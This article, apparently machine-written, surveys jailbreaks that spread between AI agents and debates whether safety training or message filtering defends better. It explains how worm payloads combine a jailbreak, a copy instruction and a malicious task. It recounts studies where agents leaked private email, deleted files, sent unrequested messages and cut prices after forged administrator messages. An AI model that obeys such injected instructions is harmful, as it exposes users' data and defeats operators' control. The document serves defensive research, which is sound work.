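# Safety training and input validation as defences against jailbreaks that spread between AI agents

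## How a jailbreak passes from one AI agent to another

A spreading jailbreak is a text or image that takes over an AI agent and makes it pass the jailbreak on to other agents by email, chat message, shared file or shared memory. Researchers often call it an AI worm, after computer worms such as the Morris worm of 1988, which copy themselves from machine to machine. Companies that run language model services can defend against it in two ways. They can train the model to refuse harmful requests and ignore illegitimate instructions (safety training), and they can check messages before the model acts on them (input validation). How much these measures limit the harm is disputed.

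An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, reads outside material, keeps memory and acts through tools. In an assistant that handles someone's email, for example, the system prompt is a standing text in which the operator of the service sets out the assistant's job and rules. The context is everything the model receives at one step: the system prompt, the user's request, the conversation so far and any emails the software has fetched. The memory is whatever the software saves outside the context and can load again later, such as a database of old mail or a persistent file. A persistent file is a memory or configuration file that the agent reloads at every session, so its contents survive when the user clears the conversation. The tools are functions that the software runs when the model's output calls them, such as sending a message or opening a web page.

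Before the model processes anything, the software joins the operator's instructions, emails and other text into one sequence. Markers show which part came from the operator and which from a stranger's email, but the markers are themselves only input, and no separate mechanism stops the model from following an instruction in the wrong part. Dark Reading's *Zero-Click GenAI Worm Spreads Malware, Poisoning Models* traces this problem back to the 1988 worm and describes it as data overlapping with control. According to OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026), a model may receive instructions from system messages, developers, users and web pages, and training has to teach it which to put first. Because the model learns this ranking, it can fail to apply it to an unusual input.

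A jailbreak is an input that makes a model do what its developer trained or instructed it not to do. Usually the attacker is the user, but in a prompt injection the attacker targets the user by placing instructions in an email, web page or file, which the agent obeys as if the user had given them. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) compares this to phishing and gives the example of an agent that is asked to deal with the night's email and ends up sending the user's bank statements to a stranger. A model trained to refuse requests for dangerous information may still do this, because email assistants routinely send documents.

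The two attacks combine when the injected text also contains an order to copy it. The text reaches the agent as a prompt injection and usually includes a jailbreak so that the model will comply. The copy in the agent's output then becomes a prompt injection for whoever reads that output next. MITRE D3FEND's *LLM Prompt Self-Replication*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, gives a similar definition and adds that attackers typically pair the copying with other instructions, such as a jailbreak or an order to leak data. The text or image that carries these instructions is the payload. An infected agent holds the payload and tends to pass it on, though each study has its own test for that.

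### The email worm of 2024

Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, built a worm of this kind, named Morris II. They tested it only in a laboratory, on an email client they had written around commercial models. The client used retrieval-augmented generation, a common way to give a model up-to-date information. It stored every email in a database along with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the email's content. When the user wanted a draft, the client retrieved the stored emails whose embeddings were closest to that of the current text and added them to the model's context.

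1. The attacker sends an email to a first user. Part of it is ordinary text, and the payload sits after that. The attacker needs no access to the user's machine and no knowledge of the model behind the client.
2. The client files the email in its database, as it files all mail.
3. Some time later the user asks the client to draft a message or a reply. The client searches the database, finds the attacker's email among the closest matches and puts it in the context with the rest.
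4. The model follows the instructions in that email. Its draft contains a normal answer, private details from the other emails in the context, and a copy of the payload.
5. The user sends the draft to a third person, whose client files it in turn. That client is now a host as well.

The attacker does nothing after the first email. Cohen and colleagues describe the payload as three joined pieces: a jailbreak $j$, an instruction to replicate $r$, and a malicious task $m$. For a model $G$, they require that

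$$G(\mathrm{pre}_1 \,\Vert\, j \,\Vert\, r \,\Vert\, m \,\Vert\, \mathrm{suf}_1) \rightarrow \mathrm{pre}_2 \,\Vert\, j \,\Vert\, r \,\Vert\, m \,\Vert\, p_2 \,\Vert\, \mathrm{suf}_2$$

where $\Vert$ joins two strings, the $\mathrm{pre}$ and $\mathrm{suf}$ terms are any harmless text, and $p_2$ is the result of the malicious task, here the private details. The pieces $j$, $r$ and $m$ come out as they went in, so the output of one model can infect the next. (The same property gives defenders something to look for, and the authors built a detector on it.) The payload shapes only what the model writes. The client still decides where the email goes, so the stolen details reach whoever the user happens to be writing to and never return to the attacker.

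The test used the mailboxes of 20 employees from the Enron corpus, a public collection of a bankrupt energy company's email. Each mailbox held 100 emails, plus the worm. Gemini 1.5 Flash then wrote 3,000 drafts: a third from a subject line alone, a third by expanding text the employee had written, and a third as replies. With 20 emails in the context, about one in five of the replies and expanded texts counted as a full success. That figure is the product of three rates: how often the client fetched the worm, how often the model copied the payload word for word, and how often it leaked at least one private item. The researchers conclude that the worm should reach a new client about once in every five emails.

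Most of the failures happened because the search didn't fetch the worm. When the worm was guaranteed to be in the context and was passed along a chain of mailboxes, the model copied it and leaked data in over 90% of cases up to the eleventh hop. The rate then fell to between 40% and 80% by the twentieth. Whether the client fetched the worm depended heavily on the worm's harmless opening paragraph. In a test that let the client fetch 70% of the mailbox, an opening about Enron got the worm into the context 77.1% of the time, compared with 19.5% for a generic greeting. An attacker who knows which organisation to target has a large advantage, but an operator who controls what the client stores and fetches has a defence that doesn't depend on the model.

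The one-in-five figure is rough. Leaving out altered copies that would still have worked makes it too low, as does requiring a leak, which the worm does not need in order to spread. Assuming that the user sends a draft with the payload and other people's details in plain view makes it too high, as does ignoring recipients whose clients already carry the worm. According to the paper, an attacker could hide the payload from a human reader but not the stolen data. The models tested are also old. At the twentieth hop, Claude 3.5 Sonnet still copied the payload nearly every time and Gemini 1.5 Pro 64% of the time, but neither result is much evidence about the models of 2026.

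Schneier, in *LLM Prompt Injection Worm*, quotes Nassi on another variant, in which a payload inside an image makes the assistant forward the whole message, so the model never has to write the payload out. The conference version of the paper, *Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen et al., 2025), renames the worm RAGworm and reports that each infected client compromises 20 new ones within one to three days.

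### Agents with no outside contact

Every client in the Morris II experiment received mail from strangers, but many systems divide the work among several agents, only one of which reads outside material. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) tested whether this protects the other agents, using chains of agents that ran on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The first agent read an email, a PDF or a web page, and the later agents (a strategist, a summariser, an editor, a writer) worked only on what earlier agents passed to them. In one arrangement every agent saw the full message history, and in the other only part of it. Lee and Tiwari compared a self-copying payload with an ordinary injection that told the first agent to pass on a single command.

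When agents saw only partial histories, the ordinary injection rarely got past the second agent. The self-copying payload kept spreading, but its success rate was about 20% lower than with full histories, because the attack ends if a single agent fails to copy it. With full histories, copying mattered less, at least for GPT-4o, where it raised the success rate by only 13.92%. In the data theft scenario, with full histories and more than three agents, the ordinary injection did better than the self-copying one by 8.48% on average. The paper's suggested explanation is that having to copy the payload gave each agent one more thing to get wrong.

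In the data theft scenario, one agent reads documents, another can open a file of personal records, and a third writes code that the system runs. No single agent can both read the attacker's text and send out the records. But the infected reader passes the payload to the records agent, which adds the data, and the code-writing agent sends the result to the attacker. Splitting powers among agents gives little protection if each one acts on whatever another agent writes. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) makes the general point that injections spread through the same trust that lets agents cooperate.

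Lee and Tiwari also found that the self-copying attack failed more often on GPT-3.5 Turbo than on the stronger GPT-4o. When the attack failed, GPT-4o had ignored the payload in 66% of cases, compared with 9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which more often did nothing or broke down with an error. GPT-4o was therefore better at recognising attacks, but when it missed one, it followed the attacker's instructions more accurately.

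A further experiment replaced the fixed chain with a simulated town of 10 to 50 agents that met in random pairs and talked. One agent was infected at the start. Each agent kept its own memory and, for each conversation, recalled the three entries that scored highest on recency, relevance and importance, with importance rated from 1 to 10 by a language model. The payload reached every agent after an average of 4.7 turns in the 10-agent town and 6.3 turns in the 20-agent town. It spread quickly at first, then more slowly as uninfected agents ran out. The payload spread this way only when it also contained text that raised its own importance rating. GPT-4o rated it 10 with that text and 1.94 without. Without the text, the infection died out after about three turns because agents recalled other memories instead. As with Morris II, the spread depended on which memories the software retrieved.

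Both papers are now dated, since they tested handmade payloads in simulated systems with models from 2024 or earlier. Lee and Tiwari tried labelling each message with the name of the agent that wrote it, which helped only when combined with other defences. Later work has moved to more realistic settings. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) describes a worm for coding assistants that persists and spreads through shared code repositories, and *AgentWorm* (2026) reports self-spreading prompts in OpenClaw, a production-scale agent ecosystem. OpenAI wrote in November 2025 that it had not yet seen real attackers adopt prompt injection on a significant scale.

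### Where a developer can act

Each step of the worm's path offers a place to break it.

| Point | What someone can do there | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Train the model to refuse harmful requests and to rank instructions by how far it should trust their source | The model's developer |
| Input | Check each message before the model acts on it | The operator of the service, and the developer where it hosts the model |
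| Output | Hold back a draft that repeats instructions from the input | The operator, and the developer where it hosts the model |
| Memory | Limit what the agent stores and recalls, for instance to mail from known senders | The operator, sometimes the user through settings |
| Tools | Run code in a sealed environment, withhold log-ins, ask before sending or buying | The operator sets the limits, the user grants access and approves actions |

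Safety training often includes adversarial training, in which the developer attacks its own model, frequently with another model, and trains it on the results. To check inputs and outputs, many operators use a guard model, a separate classifier that labels text as allowed or not. OpenAI uses both, and says monitors are useful because it can update them quickly when a new attack appears. It calls robustness through training a hard, open problem.

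OpenAI both develops and operates ChatGPT, so it can act at every point in the table. Often the roles are split. In the Morris II experiment, Google had trained Gemini, but Cohen and colleagues had built the client, and Google could not change which emails that client stored or what it sent on. With a worm, the recipient's assistant may also come from another company and run on another model. A developer protects its own users and, indirectly, the people they write to, but it has no control over the rest of the network. Operators are responsible for some of the remaining work. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* tested 14 kinds of attack on a system of six agents, and four changes to the system's architecture reduced the success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%.

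MITRE, an American non-profit, lists prompt self-replication in ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and the definition on MITRE D3FEND comes from ATLAS. PromptRiskDB's *LLM Prompt Self-Replication*, a third-party copy of the ATLAS entry, lists three mitigations: guardrails, guidelines and model alignment. These can include both checking and training, but the list does not rank them.

There are three main views on how to stop a jailbreak from spreading between agents. Some would focus on training, since a model that ignores the payload will ignore it whether it arrives in an email, a file or a chat message. Others would rely on checks that run before the model acts, which an operator can change without retraining anything. A third group expects some agents to become infected whatever anyone does, and would limit what an infected agent can reach. The disagreement comes down to five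 questions: how far transmission must fall before a spread dies out, which epidemic models help to answer; how readily current models catch a payload and pass it on; whether the defences hold against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence; which channels and agents the defences cover; and how much they reduce the agents' usefulness, for instance by blocking harmless messages.

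## The view that the model should be trained to resist

Any resistance a developer trains into a model is stored in the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so every application that uses the model has it. A company of five people that builds an email assistant on GPT-5.6 gets that resistance even if nobody there has heard of prompt injection. Resistance trained into Gemini would also have been present in the Morris II client, which Google did not control.

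Training also covers every input channel at once, because a payload has to enter the model's context to infect an agent. An operator who relies on filters has to put one on each channel, and one who screens email but forgets calendar invitations leaves the agent open to attack through those invitations.

The model also often has better information than a filter. A request to forward a message to the whole team may be an attack or the task the user opened the assistant to do, depending on who made it. The model has the user's request in its context, while a filter that looks at messages one by one does not. Filters also tend to run on smaller models, because the operator pays for them on every message, and an attacker can get past them with text that only the larger model can decode. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), a study of why safety training fails, argues that a safety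 mechanism should be about as sophisticated as the model it protects. Training meets that standard automatically, and the operator has no second model to run or misconfigure.

These advantages are greater against a worm. Morris II's success rate was proportional to how often the model copied the payload, so if nothing else changes, a developer who halves the copying rate also halves the new infections from every client that runs on the model.

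OpenAI has published the largest training run of this kind, and even OpenAI does not claim that training is enough. In *GPT-Red* (2026), the 15 July post announcing the run, it promises to keep using layered safeguards and real-time monitoring as well. So the claim to test is that training should provide most of the protection.

### From refusal examples to the instruction hierarchy

After pretraining, a language model can continue almost any text, including instructions for making a poison. Developers then change its behaviour in stages, and the first stage uses example answers. For a prompt $x$ and a desired answer $y$ made of $T$ tokens (words or pieces of words), the training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to minimise

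$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

which makes the desired answer more probable, one token at a time. The examples pair harmful requests with refusals. Developers usually add harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, paired with helpful answers, because otherwise the model starts to refuse anything that mentions a knife.

Writing full answers is slow, so the second stage uses comparisons. People, or another model working from written principles, look at two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer fits a reward model $r$ to these choices by minimising

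$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ the other one, and $\sigma$ the function that turns the difference into a probability. Reinforcement learning then changes the language model so that its answers score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Here the developer needs only prompts and a way to score the answers. Current reasoning models go through both stages.

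Neither stage deals directly with prompt injection, in which the request is often harmless in itself but comes from the wrong source. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained a model to rank instructions by source, with the operator's system message first, then the user's messages, then the contents of web pages and tool results. To teach the model to follow lower-ranked instructions that agreed with higher-ranked ones, they split a request into parts, placed the parts at different levels, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. Where instructions conflicted, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. They treated every instruction in a web page or tool result as a conflict.

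The method raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's resistance by up to 63%, depending on the attack, and also helped against types of attack not in the training data, but the model sometimes ignored or refused harmless requests. OpenAI first shipped the method in GPT-4o mini in July 2024. In a news report from that month, which techyes reposted, Olivier Godement of OpenAI said the method would stop the trick of telling a model to disregard its earlier instructions.

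The training did stop many simple versions of that trick. But an email assistant cannot ignore every instruction in an email, because its job is to deal with other people's requests. It has to work out which requests the user would want it to act on, and an attacker can write a request that sounds like one of those.

### Training a model on attacks made for it

Adversarial training comes from work on image classifiers, where researchers found that tiny changes to a picture could make a classifier mislabel it. Madry and colleagues set out the standard formula in 2017:

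$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{a \in A(x)} L(\theta; x, a)\Big]$$

For each input $x$, the developer looks for the allowed attack $a$ that causes the greatest loss $L$, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on that attack. For pictures, developers can approximate the worst attack well using calculus. Text is harder because the set of allowed attacks, $A(x)$, contains anything an attacker could write, and nobody can search it all. Developers therefore train on the attacks they have, which come from human testers, other models, or real incidents.

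Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) write in *GPT-Red*, the preprint that followed OpenAI's post, that fixed collections of attacks are small, so a model trained on them learns to resist those particular patterns and stays open to an attacker who adapts. OpenAI had already begun to replace fixed collections with a trained attacker. According to CyberScoop, it used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against the agent in its Atlas browser, with a simulator that showed the attacker how the agent would respond to each injection. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* reports that the attacker found a new class of injections and that OpenAI shipped a newly trained model in response. GPT-Red extends the same idea to many more tasks and uses far more computing power.

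### GPT-Red

GPT-Red is a language model that OpenAI built from GPT-5.5 and trained to attack other models. It trains by self-play, in which the attacker and defenders learn at the same time from each other's attempts.

1. The software draws a task from OpenAI's training tasks, with its conversation and files, and picks a defender model to carry it out.
2. It chooses a place where an outsider could have put text, usually the result of one tool call, and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as getting the defender to leak private data or delete files.
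3. GPT-Red writes an attack and tries it on the defender. It sees how the defender responded, often with the probabilities of the tokens, edits the attack and tries again until it is satisfied or out of time.
4. Programs and other language models check that the final attack obeys the rules. An invalid attack earns nothing.
5. The software inserts the attack at the chosen place, and the defender carries on with its task from there.
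6. The software scores both sides, and reinforcement learning updates both.

The scoring varies between environments, but for injections hidden in outside material it amounts to

$$R_{\text{attacker}} = V \cdot G, \qquad R_{\text{defender}} = (1 - G) \cdot T$$

where $V$ is 1 if the attack is valid, $G$ is 1 if the attacker reaches its goal, and $T$ is 1 if the defender completes the user's task. A defender that refuses everything therefore earns nothing. OpenAI says the training left the models' ordinary capabilities unaffected.

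In early trials with a single defender, the attacker settled on one narrow style of attack. Training against many defenders fixed this, because an attack that beat one model often failed on others. Wallace and colleagues trained an early attacker against nine fixed models, and many of its successful attacks failed when replayed on the other eight. This is mildly encouraging for defence against worms, which have to work on whatever model the next recipient uses. In another controlled test, a smaller GPT-5 model became more robust, and improved faster, when trained against a learning attacker than against a fixed one.

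Training GPT-Red took roughly as much computing power as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 production model, and Wallace and colleagues call it the largest documented safety training run. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The company keeps GPT-Red internal.

The rules in step 4 affect what the defender learns. GPT-Red is allowed to change a single tool result or a few ordinary files, but not privileged files such as AGENTS.md, where a user keeps standing instructions for a coding agent. These rules match a first infection fairly well, when a stranger's email arrives. They match later stages of a worm less well, because an infected agent may be able to write to a persistent file itself.

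### What the published figures measure

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human testers in a copy of an earlier public contest to plant injections in material that agents read. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of the scenarios and the humans in 13%. GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.1 without any attacks from GPT-Red or its forerunners, which it first used in training with GPT-5.2 according to the preprint and GPT-5.3 according to the post. The comparison therefore measures how good GPT-Red is as an attacker and gives no information about GPT-5.6.

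Part of GPT-Red's lead comes from repeated tries. Ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it had to submit one attack without testing it, and much better once it could test drafts on the defender. Wallace and colleagues add that humans may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not.

GPT-Red also attacked a real agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office and took orders over Slack. It prepared its messages in advance, using a description and a simulated copy of the agent. With forged data that made the message appear to come from a trusted administrator, it got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. The instruction hierarchy ranks instructions by source, so it fails when the model gets the source wrong.

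GPT-5.6 Sol, one of three versions of GPT-5.6, failed a sixth as often on OpenAI's hardest benchmark of direct injections as the best production model of four months earlier, which OpenAI does not name. In a direct injection, the attacker types into the conversation and tries to override the operator's rules. In a separate test, Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections.

A spreading jailbreak, however, reaches the agent through an email, file or message, which makes it an indirect injection. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reported that about 3.8% of "stronger" injections still succeeded, a figure that applies to indirect injections. OpenAI's post does not give the number in its text, but TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) quotes an August update to the model's system card, OpenAI's published safety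 report. The update gives average success rates for indirect attacks of 3.77% on Sol, 3.32% on a version called Terra and 2.94% on Luna, a smaller version. Indirect attacks on Sol therefore succeed about 75 times as often as direct ones. The preprint also puts the rate below 4% when GPT-Red attacks GPT-5.6 in the contest scenarios.

| Result | Test | Kind of injection | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
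| 84% against 13% | Share of contest scenarios in which GPT-Red, or humans, beat GPT-5.1 | Indirect | OpenAI |
| Six times fewer failures | OpenAI's hardest benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol against the best production model four months older | Direct | OpenAI |
| 0.05% | Share of GPT-Red's attacks that beat GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct | OpenAI |
| 3.77% | Average success of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol | Indirect | TechRepublic |
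| 11% to just under 50% | Success against GPT-5.6 of attacks, datasets and domains held out of its training | Indirect | Wallace and colleagues |

The last row shows the weakest results. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the stronger half for testing, along with one dataset from each domain and all tasks in which an agent writes software. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over half and 89% of these held-out attacks, down from 96% resistance on the average attack. That drop is large, even though OpenAI had picked many of the held-out attacks for their strength and errors in the automatic grading keep any model from a perfect score.

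OpenAI ran the contest scenarios without the protections that surround the model in its products. Wallace and colleagues note that this makes attacks look more successful than they would be in practice. But the tests come from OpenAI's own framework, and TechRepublic points out that nobody outside the company has confirmed that the gains carry over to other applications.

A success rate of 3.77% is low for a single attempt, but if attempts were independent, an attacker would have about an even chance of at least one success in 18 attempts. The average is also a poor guide to how a worm behaves once it has started. A worm that gets through carries the same text to the next agent, and if that agent runs on the same model, the text has already worked on that model once. Its chance of working again is probably far higher than the average over all attacks, most of which failed everywhere. The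 held-out results are a better guide for a payload that an attacker has selected with care.

Some tests are no longer informative. When OpenAI reran the contest's original human-written attacks on GPT-5.6, none of them worked. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August report on the versions of the model in ChatGPT, gives a perfect score on known injections against connectors, which let a model read services such as email. An earlier model, GPT-5.5 Instant, had already scored the same.

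Some evidence comes from outside the laboratories. In *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, Willison describes a public challenge in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email his assistant and make it reveal a secret. The assistant ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in the agent framework OpenClaw. None of the 6,000 attempts succeeded, which Willison connects with the effort that the big developers have put into training. If every email had had the same independent chance of success, zero successes in 6,000 would put that chance below about one in 2,000. But the attackers were volunteers, and the assistant's instructions included explicit rules against obeying emails, so the result can't be credited to training alone. The contestants were also trying to extract a secret, which a model can recognise as forbidden more easily than a request to quote a message.

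### Injections that copy themselves

On 25 September 2026 OpenAI published a post on its alignment blog, *Self-replicating prompt injections exist*. The company had come across such injections in June, while it was using GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6. CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), a detailed report in a Chinese trade publication, describes the set-up. OpenAI gave the attacker its usual goals and added a condition, which was that the injection had to make the defender repeat the injection on an output channel that others could read. In the notation above, the attacker's reward became

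$$R_{\text{attacker}} = V \cdot G \cdot C$$

with $C$ equal to 1 if the copy appeared there. The tasks were ordinary training tasks, with an emphasis on email and calendars.

In the simplest case, the user asked an assistant to answer an email about a training session. The email contained a hidden request to write the reply in Spanish and quote the original in full. The assistant did both, so its reply passed the request on to whoever read it next. In a second case, the user wanted a spreadsheet made from a dataset, and a fake system warning in the data got the agent to delete its report and copy the attack into a file. A third attack led the agent through a series of documents that each looked relevant to its task. The agent then fetched further instructions from Slack, sent an unrequested message and passed the injection on.

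A GPT-Red-style attacker built on GPT-5.4-mini found the first two attacks, which worked against GPT-5.4-mini itself. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, found the third, which worked against the same model. GPT-5.5 is a general model with no special training in attack, so an outsider might not need anything like GPT-Red to find a payload of this type.

Cross (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* that OpenAI saw no effect beyond simulated tool calls and knew of no real incident involving a self-replicating injection. The post shows that recent production models can copy an injection, but the published examples do not show how often they do so, and none involves GPT-5.6.

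OpenAI has made self-reproduction one of the goals it gives GPT-Red when training future models, and it expects those models to resist such injections better. This is still a prediction. The August report on GPT-5.6 came out before the post, and its only figure on prompt injection covers known attacks on connectors and does not measure copying separately. Results from earlier training give some reason for optimism. In the fake chain-of-thought attack, text in a web page imitates the model's private reasoning so closely that the model continues from it. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these attacks, while GPT-5.6, after training on GPT-Red's output, resisted 95.9%.

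CBINEWS raises the worry that such training could backfire by producing models that carry out the attack more discreetly. OpenAI has reported no evidence of this. Training rewards a defender only when the attacker's goal is not met, so it would not reward a model for carrying out the attack discreetly, provided the checking software detects it.

### Why trained resistance fails

*Jailbroken*, by Wei and colleagues, gives the best-known account of why safety training fails, and it names two causes. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to be safe, and an attacker can write a prompt that sets the first two against the third. For example, an attacker may ask for an answer that opens with a cheerful agreement, after which a refusal is an unlikely continuation.

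An agent that handles email faces this conflict constantly, because it is supposed to be useful to the people who write in. Supporters of training can reply that the instruction hierarchy gives the model a rule for which instruction to follow in such conflicts. That reply holds as long as the model correctly identifies where each instruction came from. The fake chain-of-thought attack and the vending machine messages both worked by making a stranger's text appear to come from a more trusted source. The reply is partly right, because training on fake chains of thought removed most of the first weakness, but only after OpenAI had found the attack.

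Wei and colleagues called the second cause mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so the model understands some inputs well but has never learned to refuse them. Their example was a harmful request in Base64, a way of encoding data as letters and digits. GPT-4 could read the request and answered it, while GPT-3.5 Turbo could not read it well enough to be at risk. On this account, a larger model trained in the same way can be vulnerable to more attacks than a smaller one.

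Self-play partly answers this objection because it produces far more varied attacks than people can write and turns ordinary tasks into safety training, so that the two overlap more. The held-out results give this some support, since GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of attacks from datasets and domains absent from its training. However, the model seems to have improved mostly against the kinds of attack that its training emphasised. Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red has had less practice with images, attacks spread over several turns and requests for prohibited content. In the August report, OpenAI tested the ChatGPT versions of GPT-5.6 on multi-turn jailbreaks seeking prohibited content, without the usual safeguards, and found them comparable to recent predecessors. These results fit the pattern, but they are weak evidence because OpenAI calls them directional and ran the models with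 little reasoning.

Qi, Panda and colleagues made a different criticism in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), which is that safety training had mostly taught the models they tested how to start a refusal. They compared safety-trained chat models with the same models before that training, token by token, and the two differed mainly in the first few tokens of an answer. When they forced a model without safety training to begin with a standard phrase of refusal, it became nearly as safe as the trained one. When they forced a trained model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, to begin with a few tokens of a harmful answer, the attack success rate rose from near zero to over 50%.

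This matters more for agents than for chatbots. A chatbot that refuses usually does so at once, but an infected email assistant may write a good reply and add the payload at the end, as the Morris II drafts did, so nothing in the first sentence calls for a refusal. Qi and colleagues proposed training on answers that begin harmfully and then turn back to a refusal, which made the models much harder to attack in this way. GPT-Red's defenders may get a similar benefit because their reward depends on the outcome of the whole task, so a mistake late in the task lowers the reward as much as one at the start. In several of the transcripts in the preprint, GPT-5.6's reasoning labels the inserted text an injection in the middle of a task, and the model then continues the task. However, Wallace and colleagues did not measure depth in Qi's sense, and today's reasoning models differ a good deal from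 Llama 2.

The objection most relevant to worms is that refusal examples teach a model to refuse harmful content, and a worm's payload need not contain any. A model that reliably withholds poison recipes can still quote an email in full when the email contains an instruction to do so, as GPT-5.4-mini did in OpenAI's test. A reply in Spanish with the original message underneath would pass any check for harmful content.

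The natural reply is the instruction hierarchy, under which a model judges an instruction by its source rather than by how dangerous the request looks. A model that reliably ignored instructions in emails would ignore a request to copy, and GPT-Red's reward already penalises a defender that falls for an injection. However, GPT-Red may not have covered reproduction as an attacker's goal. The preprint's examples of goals for indirect attacks are leaking data, running untrusted code and destroying files, all of which look like attacks once the model has noticed them. Adding reproduction to these goals should help when the attacker's instruction is explicit.

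Cases without an explicit instruction are harder. People routinely quote, forward and summarise each other's messages, and email programs often include the earlier thread by default. An assistant that copies a payload because its user asked it to forward the message has obeyed the hierarchy and still spread the worm. To train against this, the developer would have to penalise the assistant for doing what its user asked, or teach it to leave the payload out when it forwards the message.

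## The view that messages should be checked before the model acts on them

Supporters of input validation would put the main defence in separate software that checks each message before the model acts on it, and usually each answer before it leaves the service. Safety training gives an email assistant little reason to refuse when its own user asks it to forward an infected message, but the software can still block the message because it doesn't depend on the model's decision.

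Speed is the best argument for checking messages first. Adversarial training on the scale of GPT-Red takes a great deal of computing power, and users don't benefit until the company has tested and released the retrained model. An operator can add a rule to a filter within hours of seeing a new payload. According to *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026), guardrails are attractive because operators can update them without retraining the model and can switch them on only where they are needed.

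Checking messages also works when somebody else trained the model. Xu, Chang and colleagues point out in *Safety Context Injection* (2026) that many operators reach a model only through its developer's interface and cannot change its weights. The builders of the Morris II client, for example, could have put a filter in front of Gemini even though they could not have retrained it. Operators can also put filters in front of old models that stay in products after their developers have stopped training them.

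Checks also leave a record. When a filter flags a payload, the operator has the text, the sender and the time, and can search other mailboxes for the same text, whereas a payload that a trained model ignores often goes unnoticed. The record is especially useful against a worm, because a worm's copies tend to resemble one another.

A worm also has to pass through the model twice, as input and then as output, so a filter on the output can stop the spread even after the model has obeyed the payload. This doesn't work if the software forwards the original message without the model having to write anything.

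### What counts as an invalid message

Whether a check works depends on what it is supposed to catch, and "invalid" can mean four different things.

| Meaning | Example | What the check needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed | An email full of invisible characters | The message itself |
| Out of scope | A request for tax advice sent to an airline's booking assistant | What the service is for |
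| Harmful in content | A request for help with a chemical weapon | Which subjects the developer forbids |
| Carrying instructions without authority | A stranger's email that tells the assistant what to put in its replies | Who wrote each piece of text, and what the user asked for |

Ordinary software can catch malformed messages with little computation. Cohen and colleagues considered limiting message length because many payloads are long, but attackers can shorten a payload and many legitimate emails are long. Limits on topic suit a narrow service but do little for an email assistant, whose users receive messages about anything.

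Most published filters look for harmful content, which a worm's payload doesn't need to contain. *Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI* (Mia, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 116 attacks and 63 defences, counts a prompt injection as a jailbreak only if it gets past an explicit safety policy, so it excludes injections that merely redirect an authorised task. That boundary is reasonable, but it means a good score on jailbreak detection is weak evidence that a filter will stop a worm whose payload is only a request for a quotation.

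Instructions without authority are the hardest to catch. Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, gives a short proof of why. Suppose one company lets its assistant send out a certain contact address and another forbids it, and the request, the stored record and the reply are identical in both cases. A filter given only those texts must reach the same verdict for both companies, so it is wrong about one of them. Xiao built 64 such pairs. A filter without the policy got 64 of the 128 cases right, which is what random guessing would achieve on average, and one with the policy got all of them right.

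The result is true almost by construction, but it means that giving the classifier the policy, the sender's identity or the user's request can fix this problem, while a better classifier without that information won't.

### Text statistics and guard models

In 2023 one well-known type of automated jailbreak added a string of near-gibberish to a harmful request, after an optimisation program had adjusted the string until the model complied. Several research groups responded with filters based on perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is according to a language model. For a message of $n$ tokens, the filter computes the average

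$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

and blocks the message if the result is above a threshold. Other groups had a second model paraphrase each message, which destroyed the optimised string and usually kept the meaning. A third approach altered several copies of the message at random, collected an answer to each and took a majority vote, at the price of running the model many times.

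These defences suited earlier attacks. Candogan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models*, note that later attack programs avoid the perplexity filter by writing fluent text. They also describe paraphrasing and similar methods as either computationally demanding or weak against attacks that rewrite the whole prompt.

A worm can be fluent too. OpenAI's tests included a request to reply in Spanish and quote the original, and paraphrasing it would leave the request the same. An early run of Xiao's experiments offers some indirect evidence. Xiao wrote 12 versions of a payload that asked an agent to do a harmless sum and pass the request on. None spread in its original wording, but six did after a model had reworded them.

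Guard models are often small language models, and many return a category, such as violence, along with the verdict. Anyone can download Llama Guard, Meta's guard model.

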